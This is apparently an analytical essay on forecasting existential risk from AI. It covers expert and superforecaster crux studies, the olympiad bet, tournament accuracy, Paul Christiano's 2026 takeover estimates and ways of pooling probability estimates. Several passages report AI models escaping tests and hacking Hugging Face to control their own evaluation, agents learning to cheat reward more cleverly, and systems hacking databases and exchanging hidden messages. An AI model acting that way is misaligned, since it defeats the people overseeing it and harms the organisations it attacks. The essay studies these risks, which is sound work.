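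Faster progress could therefore matter more to sceptics than the milestone scores suggest. Suppose a sceptic with these figures came to believe that everything they had expected before 2200 would happen before 2100. Their estimate of the risk by 2100 would rise from 7.6% to about 20%, which is equivalent to updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3. But METR's software trend is weak evidence for this change, because sceptics expect a long delay largely because of robots, adoption and human institutions.

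Definitions account for some of the disagreement. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the sceptics gave a median estimate of 1%, about ten times their estimate for an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's median was 32%. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought extremely bad outcomes about five times as likely as extinction, and found the focus on extinction potentially misleading. The commenter also asked whether AI "displaces" humans if people choose to follow advisers that truly represent their interests. Someone who counts that as displacement could give an early date for it without being worried.

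### The conditional-trees study

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name a series of events, each with a later deadline than the last, that would change their estimate of the risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then scored a shortlist, to which the researchers added popular questions from forecasting websites. The risk in this study was that the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a direct cause. The superforecasters' average estimate was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%.

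The table gives average scores, again as a percentage of the value of knowing the outcome itself.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world responds badly | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel or the internet | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
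| By 2030, revenue from deep learning has doubled every two years | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2030, AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| By 2030, AI does much of companies' purchasing unaided | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| By 2040, AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Superforecasters mostly learned more from questions about harms than from questions about capabilities, with revenue as the main exception. The experts' answers showed a less clear pattern. They gave a high score to the question of whether AI would match human intelligence by 2040, and they generally learned much more from questions about 2040 to 2070 than from those about 2030.

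A faster trend bears directly on the 2040 question. Experts put the chance of a yes at 60% on average, and thought a yes would multiply the risk by 1.4. If, for example, a shorter doubling time raised an expert's probability of a yes from 60% to 80%, their estimate of the risk would rise by about a fifth. On average, superforecasters said a yes would not change the risk.

These scores are fragile. One superforecaster produced most of the 3.55% score for AI shutting people out of ordinary life, by giving that event a 0.5% chance and saying it would raise the risk a hundredfold. Without that person, the average falls to about 0.5%. Only four experts scored the 2040 question, and no difference between any two questions was statistically significant. All eight superforecasters had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and the experts came from its list of candidates. The agreement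 between the two studies is therefore much weaker evidence than a replication with new people would be.

Each score also covers only one event, and several together could move people much further. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters' average estimate of the risk rose from 0.94% to 6.2% when they were asked to suppose that AI had killed a million people without an adequate response and that experts also judged that pathogens capable of causing extinction would soon be cheap to make.

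### Predicted and actual changes of mind

Both studies rely on people's predictions of how they would update, and those predictions can be poor. Most concerned participants expected new AI policies to change their estimates little, but three then lowered theirs because of policymakers' interest. Two of the seven superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey in early 2024 had roughly quadrupled their estimates since July 2023, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues do not know whether events or thinking through the scenarios caused the increases.

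Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median answer was that two escalating AI disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, below the group's original estimate. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the 37 questions.

The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general. The questions also date from spring 2023, almost two years before METR published its first time horizons, and none of them is about a doubling time.

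### The cruxes in late 2026

Advances in AI have already made at least one of the questions out of date. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an open problem on the Hilbert or Millennium lists. The median sceptic gave 20%. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. For the question to formally resolve yes, a panel must still agree that AI supplied the key pieces.

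The participants' own answers imply that this should barely change their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would go from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's median would be 20%, slightly lower than if no such proof had arrived by the deadline. The proof came three years early, so it is stronger evidence of fast progress than the participants had in mind. But someone who raises their estimate sharply because of it has changed their view of what mathematical ability implies about the risk, as well as of how soon that ability would arrive.

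The July 2026 incident, in which two OpenAI test models escaped and hacked Hugging Face, may be more relevant. One question was whether developers would try to disable a system that cost at least $10 million after it sought power, and autonomous hacking qualifies. If OpenAI disabled the models after the attack and they cost enough, the answer is yes. The incident did far too little damage to count as one of the disasters in the study, and it does not settle the best shared crux, which requires an evaluator to find that AI has all three abilities.

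A yes would double the median sceptic's estimate, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study said that a similar event would multiply theirs by 2.4 on average. So a hacking incident that hurt nobody could move sceptics more than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The superforecasters may have pictured something more alarming, though, and could reasonably update less on an attack that did so little damage.

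The sceptics' best crux is whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament will put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. There is little sign of this so far. In mid-2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave only a 2.4% chance to a much broader catastrophe by 2100.

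## The mathematics olympiad forecasts and credit for predicting speed

Both sides in the debates over AI risk said their views would change most if people they already trusted changed their minds, so whom they trust matters a lot. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. But many people have made forecasts about AI capabilities that can now be checked, and some predicted the speed of progress much better than others. Their success may tempt people to trust them more about catastrophe too.

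### Two forecasts from 2021

The best-known example comes from an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent training language models on human feedback. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, and Yudkowsky thought it could advance in sudden jumps. In transcripts from 2021, they and Cotra discuss questions such as how big a jump the Go-playing program AlphaGo had been. Yudkowsky thought the world economy was more likely to double within four years, at some point before the world ends, in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own.

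Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a disagreement that events would settle soon. The one they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students in which a gold medal usually takes four or five full solutions. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds, then gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. He set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) and took Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, since Yudkowsky had not increased it.

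The two deadlines differed slightly. In a clarification on Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, Christiano said the confusion came from early remarks about "the end of 2025", which both men made before he worked out the terms. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

### What the result was evidence of

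The likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or one bit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour. By his own probabilities, each man could expect to gain only about a twentieth of a bit from the bet.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. His credence in transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his credence in a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2.0 and 2.3. He said he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. This happened in 2025, when the winning systems failed on the sixth problem.

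Christiano's post gives no update for catastrophe, but invented numbers can roughly illustrate one. Suppose the chance of a hard takeoff is 30%, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% after a hard takeoff and 15% otherwise. The overall risk is then 22.5%, close to the 22% chance of AI takeover that Longterm Wiki reports from Christiano's 2023 post *My views on doom*. Raising the chance of a hard takeoff to 50% raises the overall risk to 27.5%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

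Even that may be too much, because the result is better evidence of fast progress than of sudden progress. AI reached silver-medal level in July 2024 and gold a year later, which looks more like a quick climb than a jump. After the result, a commenter on Christiano's post remarked that people had confused slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano believed in both. The olympiad result counts against his slow timelines but is weak evidence about smoothness. He had warned that it would be a poor test of continuous progress in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem proving, and a poor test of trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

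Christiano originally suggested that anyone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if he won. This is Bayes' rule with people in place of hypotheses:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the person gave to what happened

A commenter thought giving 1.05 times the weight would be more reasonable than doubling it. Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote and agreed that neither man had thought about the question carefully enough to justify doubling. The rule works when a forecast comes from the worldview under test, but these forecasts came from a few hours' thought about contest problems. Another commenter had put the chance at 30%, and by the same rule would deserve nearly four times Christiano's weight on everything, including human extinction.

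Yudkowsky and Christiano both took the risk seriously, so the result doesn't favour a worried person over a sceptic either. If, for illustration, Yudkowsky's estimate is 95% and Christiano's is 22%, trusting them equally gives an average of 58.5%. Doubling Yudkowsky's weight raises the average to about 71%, but multiplying his weight by 1.05 raises the average by less than one percentage point.

### The 2022 tournament

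The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lets us compare more and less worried people. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

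By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute reviewed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters', a ratio the institute does not report.

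| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Christiano's 8% forecast for the olympiad was close to the experts' figure. He gave the outcome that occurred half the probability Yudkowsky did, but about 3.5 times the probability superforecasters gave on a similar question.

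The ratio for a typical question is 2.5. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but the outcomes are far from independent, because all four scores rose when language models improved faster than expected. Together, the outcomes therefore favor the view that AI experts are better at forecasting AI progress by a ratio of more than 2.5 but much less than 65.

Perhaps the experts did better on AI because experts usually overestimate how fast their own field will change, and AI happened to change quickly. Climate experts also predicted faster change than superforecasters did, but they were wrong. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million.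 The true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant.

This is only weak evidence that no connection exists. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and if participants differ little in skill, a few dozen questions cannot rank them reliably. The tournament also measured how well people predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. But skill at predicting other people's forecasts may not carry over to predicting events.

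### How far trust can move an estimate

The median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Someone who trusts the groups equally would average these to 1.69%. If the experts' better forecasts of AI progress earn them 2.5 times the weight, the average becomes

(0.38% + 2.5 × 3%) / 3.5 = 2.25%

That is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.34 for extinction. A weight of 65 would give 2.96%, and the average could not exceed 3% at any weight, because that is the experts' own estimate.

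This calculation assumes that skill at predicting speed carries over fully to predicting harm. Suppose instead that whichever group is better at predicting speed has a 60% chance (an invented number) of being better at predicting harm. After the update, the experts have a 71% chance of being better at speed but a 54% chance of being better at harm (0.71 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.4). Weighting the estimates by the chances for harm gives 1.80%, a rise one-fifth as large as with full carryover.

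### Does the skill carry over?

Credit for predicting speed probably carries over poorly to predictions of harm. People can forecast speed by extending a trend, and in the tournament a simple algorithm that did this was more accurate than the individual forecasters. No such trend exists for AI takeovers, so a person who foresaw fast progress this way has no similar method for foreseeing harm.

Forecasts of AI progress can be wrong even when their assumptions are largely right. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when companies could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), her assumptions held up very well, but the date she forecast, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Predicting catastrophe from capabilities requires a longer chain of inference, involving politics and human behaviour as well as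 technology.

Risk estimates also seem to reflect a general outlook. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, suggests that people may disagree about how fragile the world is and how well governments respond to danger. An olympiad medal doesn't test either of these beliefs.

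Recruitment may have made the link between speed and danger look stronger than it is. A commenter on the tournament's announcement points out that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. People who join such a movement may believe that AI is both advancing fast and dangerous, even if neither belief supports the other.

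Hanania's November 2026 essay *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* draws the same distinction from the sceptical side. Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Someone who predicted both rapid improvement and these economic effects has so far been right about the improvement and early or wrong about the effects. This is a fair point against anyone claiming general foresight. It is weaker against fears of a takeover, because a takeover could follow a sudden gain in capability without much economic disruption first.

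The best argument on the other side is that the mistake behind the superforecasters' olympiad forecast may also have made their extinction forecast too low. If they gave the olympiad result 2.3% and extinction 0.38% because nothing like either had happened before, the first error is evidence against the second estimate. A method that underrates unprecedented events in AI probably also underrates unprecedented harms from AI. This justifies raising the 0.38%, though it doesn't show by how much. On climate technology, the same caution made the superforecasters more accurate than the experts.

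A forecaster may also have given a low risk estimate because they expected AI to progress slowly. They should correct that estimate even if they don't come to trust anyone else more. Superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%, so their estimates of near-term risk probably need some correction. The correction to risk by 2100 should be small for forecasters who, like the sceptics in the 2023 debate, already expected powerful AI by then.

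Another commenter on the announcement notes that some of the best-performing forecasters, including the group Samotsvety, put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter admits that the sample is tiny and that shared social circles could explain the higher estimates.

A record of predicting how AI systems misbehave would be more relevant than a record of predicting speed. For years, safety researchers warned that systems trained to earn rewards might cheat, seek power and hide what they had done. Several recent incidents fit that description. They are small, but they are direct evidence about harm, and Christiano emphasizes them in his latest warnings.

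### Christiano's warning

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as long known for believing that AI would take off "relatively gradually". On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

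Two months later, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In the lecture, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth, while humans are as powerless to stop them as one person facing the US military. Many people would probably die, but the definition does not require it. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he hopes the actual chance is much lower because they won't. He also says that the probability can't be calculated from a model or from comparable past events.

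On a podcast the following week, Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reads this as about 10%. Moving from 4% to 10% in two months would imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%, so the remark doesn't show how much his estimate changed.

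Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that his credence in sustained acceleration rose from 50% to about two thirds in two months, a likelihood ratio of 2. He cited the surge of AI results in mathematics and METR's findings at Anthropic. If all the risk over the next year came through sustained acceleration and nothing else changed, this update would raise his estimate of the risk only from 4% to 5.3%. A rise to 10% would also require him to expect the acceleration to come sooner or to be more dangerous.

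Much of the change since 2023 may be about timing. A person could believe in both a 22% chance of takeover at any time and a 15% chance within three years if they thought most of the danger was close. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), thezvi remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is very close to one he might have drawn in 2016. Christiano says there that the most obvious way he has been wrong is that AI has moved much faster than he expected. His record of predicting speed therefore doesn't support his warning, which has to be judged on the reasons he gives.

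One reason is how companies train AI agents. Christiano argues that reinforcement learning teaches agents to want high scores for their own sake. When developers penalise cheating, the agents sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the July attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, since the agents gained control of the computers that ran their own evaluation, though they did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely. thezvi thinks many people will doubt that a similar incident with stronger AI would be hard to recover from, and notes that an AI might stop once it had its reward.

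Christiano also doubts that current methods of control will last. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he told reporters in October that training on human feedback would probably break down at some point, and that people would soon need AI to check AI because they could no longer follow much of the work. His research organisation is working on an alternative, but he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%. These problems would remain if progress were slower, so they raise the risk in both the slow and the fast world.

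Christiano's concern about security has more to do with speed. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company built a dangerous model and paused, a rival could steal the model and carry on. He thinks adequate security might take 6 to 12 months to build, and wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until it is ready. A company with five years to prepare could easily spare those months, but one that builds superintelligence next year could not. If he is right, the difference in risk between the fast world and the slow one is larger.

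Christiano sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the industry does not slow down. Buck Shlegeris gave the same figure after METR's report and implied a takeover risk of at least one in six. If Christiano's risk for the year is about 10% and comes entirely from superintelligence, he puts the chance of takeover after its arrival at roughly 30%, or somewhat more if he expects companies to slow down. So two people can agree on the speed of AI progress and still differ about the danger by a factor of nearly two.

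## One writer's revised estimate and the objection to such numbers

Christiano says that no model can yield the probability of an AI takeover, but Liam Robins has twice published estimates from a simple model he built. In June 2025 Robins, then a mathematics student, put his probability of doom at 3.38%. In August 2026, he raised it to 17.42% in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*. The change multiplies the odds by six, while most of the earlier calculations for faster progress gave ratios between 1 and 2. Because Robins shows his working, we can separate what he learned about AI from what he changed in his method.

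### A chain of 11 claims

The model starts from a list of 11 claims by Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, who argues that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. Robins merges two of the claims, about safe development and a manageable pace, into one about catching a dangerous system. He assigns no probability to the last claim, that worrying about doom is bad reasoning. The table shows his probabilities for the rest.

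| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| People can align a superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
| People will catch and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
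| If AI is aligned, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |

The following arithmetic reproduces the totals that Robins publishes. In 2026, the probability that all of the first eight claims are false is

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 32.9%

Doom is also possible if AI itself is no threat. By Robins's numbers, there is a 46.6% chance that superhuman AI arrives but is physically harmless, naturally good, uninterested in conquest or successfully aligned, and a fifth of these futures still end badly. That adds 9.3 percentage points, bringing the total to 42.2%. The same calculation with the 2025 numbers gives 37.5%. Robins calls these totals his "inside view", meaning what he would believe if he ignored everyone else's opinion.

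In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a 2025 debate with Robins, Shapira warned that the claims are not independent and that multiplying their probabilities gives only a rough approximation. The multiplication is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier claims having failed, but few people can keep seven failures in mind while estimating the eighth. Some of the inputs are also weakly supported. Robins said in the debate that he based the 80% for peace on "vibes", and lowering it to 70% would add 4.7 points to the 2026 total, as much as the whole year's evidence did.

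### What a year of evidence changed

The rise from 37.5% to 42.2% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Fast progress directly affected only the first claim. Robins cut the chance of a late AGI from 15% to 5%, citing the spread of AI agents and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. That change alone raises the inside view to 42.0%, a ratio of 1.20.

Robins already gave AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2040, so even certainty that it would arrive by then would have raised his inside-view estimate only to 44.2%.

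His other two changes nearly cancel out. AI systems had hacked into other organisations' databases and sent one another hidden messages while admitting that such things were wrong. Robins took this as weak evidence against the idea that intelligence brings goodness, and he had also become more doubtful that objective moral truths exist. He halved the probability he gives that idea, which adds 5.0 points to his estimate. But the incidents were small, people noticed them, and companies and governments responded. Many people in AI safety had feared that AI would go from harmless to catastrophic in one jump, and Robins now thinks a gradual rise more likely. He is therefore more hopeful that people would catch a misaligned system, which removes 4.7 points.

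Robins's estimate depends heavily on this last judgement. A shorter doubling time leaves people less time to act on warnings, and if Robins had instead concluded that faster progress cut the chance of catching a misaligned AGI from 20% to 10%, his inside-view estimate would have been 51.6% and the year's likelihood ratio about 1.8.

### Where the rest of the increase came from

In 2025 Robins did not publish his inside view as his final answer. He multiplied it by three "Bayes factors", another name for likelihood ratios: 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was low, and 0.6 because AI developers and top officials seemed unworried. Together they cut the estimate by a factor of 11, from 37.5% to 3.38%. (An earlier version of the post had given 2.76%. Robins raised it after an Anthropic paper on misaligned agents persuaded him that AI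 was less likely to be aligned by default.)

In 2026 he dropped the first and third factors. He replaced the second with a weighted average of his own 42.22% and the superforecasters' median of 0.88%, which comes from the LEAP survey:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

The next table makes his changes one at a time. A different order would divide the increase somewhat differently.

| Change | Estimate |
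|---|---|
| Starting point in 2025 | 3.4% |
| New probabilities for the claims | 3.8% |
| No discount for unworried insiders | 6.3% |
| No discount for failed prophecies | 8.4% |
| Averaging with the superforecasters at 80% weight instead of multiplying by 0.2 | 9.1% |
| Lowering their weight to 60% | 17.4% |

New beliefs about AI account for less than half a percentage point of the 14-point rise. Applying the new method to the 2025 inside view gives 15.5%, and by that measure the new beliefs still add only 1.9 points. Robins says plainly that most of the increase came from changing his model, though the two titles alone don't show this.

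The largest step is the change in the superforecasters' weight, which Robins calls largely arbitrary. Each ten-point change in that weight moves the final figure by about four points, more than twice the effect of the year's evidence. He would have published 21.6% with a weight of 50%, and 13.3% with a weight of 70%, so the two decimal places in "17.42%" mean very little. In the 2025 debate he said a 95% range for his estimate would run from about one in a thousand to 80% or 90%, which includes both headline figures.

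Part of the change in method was a response to evidence, however. Robins lowered the superforecasters' weight from 80% to 60% partly because of their poor record on AI progress. This changes the odds that they are right, rather than he, from 4:1 to 3:2, which is equivalent to evidence against them with a likelihood ratio of 2.7. That is close to the ratio of 2.5 by which AI experts beat superforecasters on a typical AI question in the 2022 tournament. But Robins applies this ratio in full to predictions of harm, although it was measured on predictions of the speed of AI progress.

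### When an opinion is a likelihood ratio

Robins now says the old discounts were a mistake, and they were, for more than one reason. The simplest is that he multiplied the probability by likelihood ratios, which should multiply the odds. If he had applied the same three factors to the odds, his 2025 estimate would have been 5.1%. Applying the overall discount implied by the published 3.38% to the odds of his 2026 inside view would give about 4.1%, slightly above the 3.8% in the table.

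Shapira raised a more basic problem in the debate. People would see that humanity had never gone extinct whether or not the world was going to end in 2027, so the likelihood ratio of that observation is 1. Robins agreed that he should not have called this a Bayes factor. The record of failed prophecies could still be evidence of how reliable alarming predictions are, since many concerned famines and other disasters that would have left survivors to record whether the predictions came true. But that is evidence about the people making the predictions, and Robins now argues that Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers have little in common with past prophets.

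The factor for unworried insiders depended on whether insiders who saw danger would speak up. Robins argued in 2026 that many would stay quiet because of competition, career worries or a belief that the benefits are worth the risk. If silence is equally likely whether or not doom is coming, it is not evidence either way. Warnings are then not evidence either, because the probabilities of silence and warning must add up to 1 in each case. So Robins can't consistently treat the old silence as meaningless and the recent warnings from Amodei and others as alarming. It is more natural to say that the silence was mildly reassuring and the warnings should now raise the estimate.

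He had said in the debate that he would weaken this factor if insiders began to show that they were worried, and he did so when that happened. He also changed the three factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 during the debate, mainly because of arguments about whose opinions should count. This raised his estimate from 3% to 8% in about an hour. Starting from that 8%, the odds had multiplied by about 2.4 by August 2026, instead of by six.

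### Four ways to combine two estimates

Robins writes that he wishes there were an established rule for updating on someone else's estimate. Philosophers have proposed several. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, take Bayes' rule as the standard. Another person's credence is then evidence like any other, and its weight depends on how well that person's reports track the truth. To use the superforecasters' 0.88% this way, Robins would have to estimate how much more likely they are to give such a low figure if no catastrophe is coming than if one is. Someone who thinks the superforecasters would have said 0.88% either way should ignore the figure, even if they are good at forecasting elections.

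People rarely know these probabilities, so they use shortcuts. Robins uses a linear average, which is a weighted mean of the forecast probabilities. A second shortcut averages the logarithms of the odds, and a third multiplies the odds. Easwaran and colleagues favour multiplication and show that it matches Bayes' rule if the chance of someone reporting a credence q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. The table applies all three to Robins's 42.22% and the superforecasters' 0.88%. The last column gives the likelihood ratio each result implies for the superforecasters' opinion.

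| Method | Result | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average, 60% weight on superforecasters | 17.4% | 0.29 |
| Average of log-odds, same weights | 4.9% | 0.07 |
| Multiplying the odds | 0.6% | 0.009 |

The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of 27. Robins says he could have averaged logarithmically but does not give the result, which is not far above his 2025 figure.

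Multiplying odds suits people with separate evidence. Easwaran and colleagues borrow the example of a doctor who is 97% confident in a dosage and asks a colleague, who independently arrives at 96%. The doctor should become more confident, but averaging would lower that confidence. Multiplying the odds raises it to 99.9%. The result also doesn't depend on the order in which the doctor hears other opinions. Under averaging, someone at 30% who meets a person at 50% and then one at 80% ends at 60%, but meeting them in the opposite order leads to 52.5%. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) prove that multiplication is the only standard rule that avoids this problem when the revised opinion feeds into a person's other beliefs.

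But multiplying gives badly wrong results when people have the same evidence. Two people who have read the same papers and both put the risk at 10% would each drop to 1.2% after comparing estimates. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) base the choice of rule on whether people's opinions come from shared or private information. Robins and the superforecasters mostly rely on the same public information about AI and interpret it differently, so 0.6% is the hardest of the three results to defend.

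Choosing between 17.4% and 4.9% is harder. A linear average depends little on how low the lower figure is. If the superforecasters had said 0.0088% instead of 0.88%, Robins's answer would have fallen only to 16.9%, while the average of log-odds would have fallen from 4.9% to 0.3%. The linear average is reasonable if Robins thinks there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters' whole approach is right and a 40% chance that his is, because the overall probability is then the weighted average of the two figures. It is less reasonable if he thinks both approaches are partly right.

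The two estimates also concern different events. Robins estimates the chance of doom, which may mean extinction, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The survey's threshold is lower, so the real disagreement is wider than the figures suggest. The end date also matters. Using the superforecasters' 2100 figure of 2.4% would raise the linear average only to 18.3% but the log-odds average to 8.7%.

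### The case against such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but object that a government needs reasons it can explain to the people whose freedom it restricts. They find only three ways to justify a forecast to a sceptic.

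Insurers predict a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

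Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of an asteroid strike that would end civilisation, even though nobody has recorded one. Small strikes are common, the frequency of strikes varies regularly with their size, and physics shows how large an impact must be to darken the sky. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. The inputs to Robins's chain are guesses, although the chain resembles such a theory.

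That leaves trust in the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show who is good at estimating very small risks. Imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who knows it too but never goes below 1%. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times. If ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows roughly as

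1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score

The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and the Brier score depends on the squared error. With ε at 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to know that the risk is 1% and not one in a million. It is weaker when the probabilities differ by more percentage points. If someone gave a 40% chance to events that happen 5% of the time, about a dozen forecasts would reveal the error. Robins's 42% can't be tested this way because a dozen similar events don't exist, which is again the problem of the missing reference class.

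The results of the 2022 tournament fit this criticism. Even after months of debate, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high overall, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They also point out that under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite, so forecasters have an incentive to err on the high side.

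Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a narrower objection. It separates "proximate" estimates that people can check against results, such as how often current alignment techniques fail, from the "ultimate" estimate of doom. A likelihood ratio for faster progress involves both kinds. METR can measure whether the doubling time has shortened, but nobody can yet measure how much more dangerous faster progress makes the world.

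### Belief and Plausibility

Another response is to keep the numbers but let each person give more than one. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the policy research group Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) starts by distinguishing randomness from ignorance. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but they also don't know what is on the other three sides.

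Lohn describes such a state with three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for an outcome (C), the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). For a star they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Three measures follow:

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

Belief in a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has one. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have one too. The probability is 1/3, which assumes that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the seen ones.

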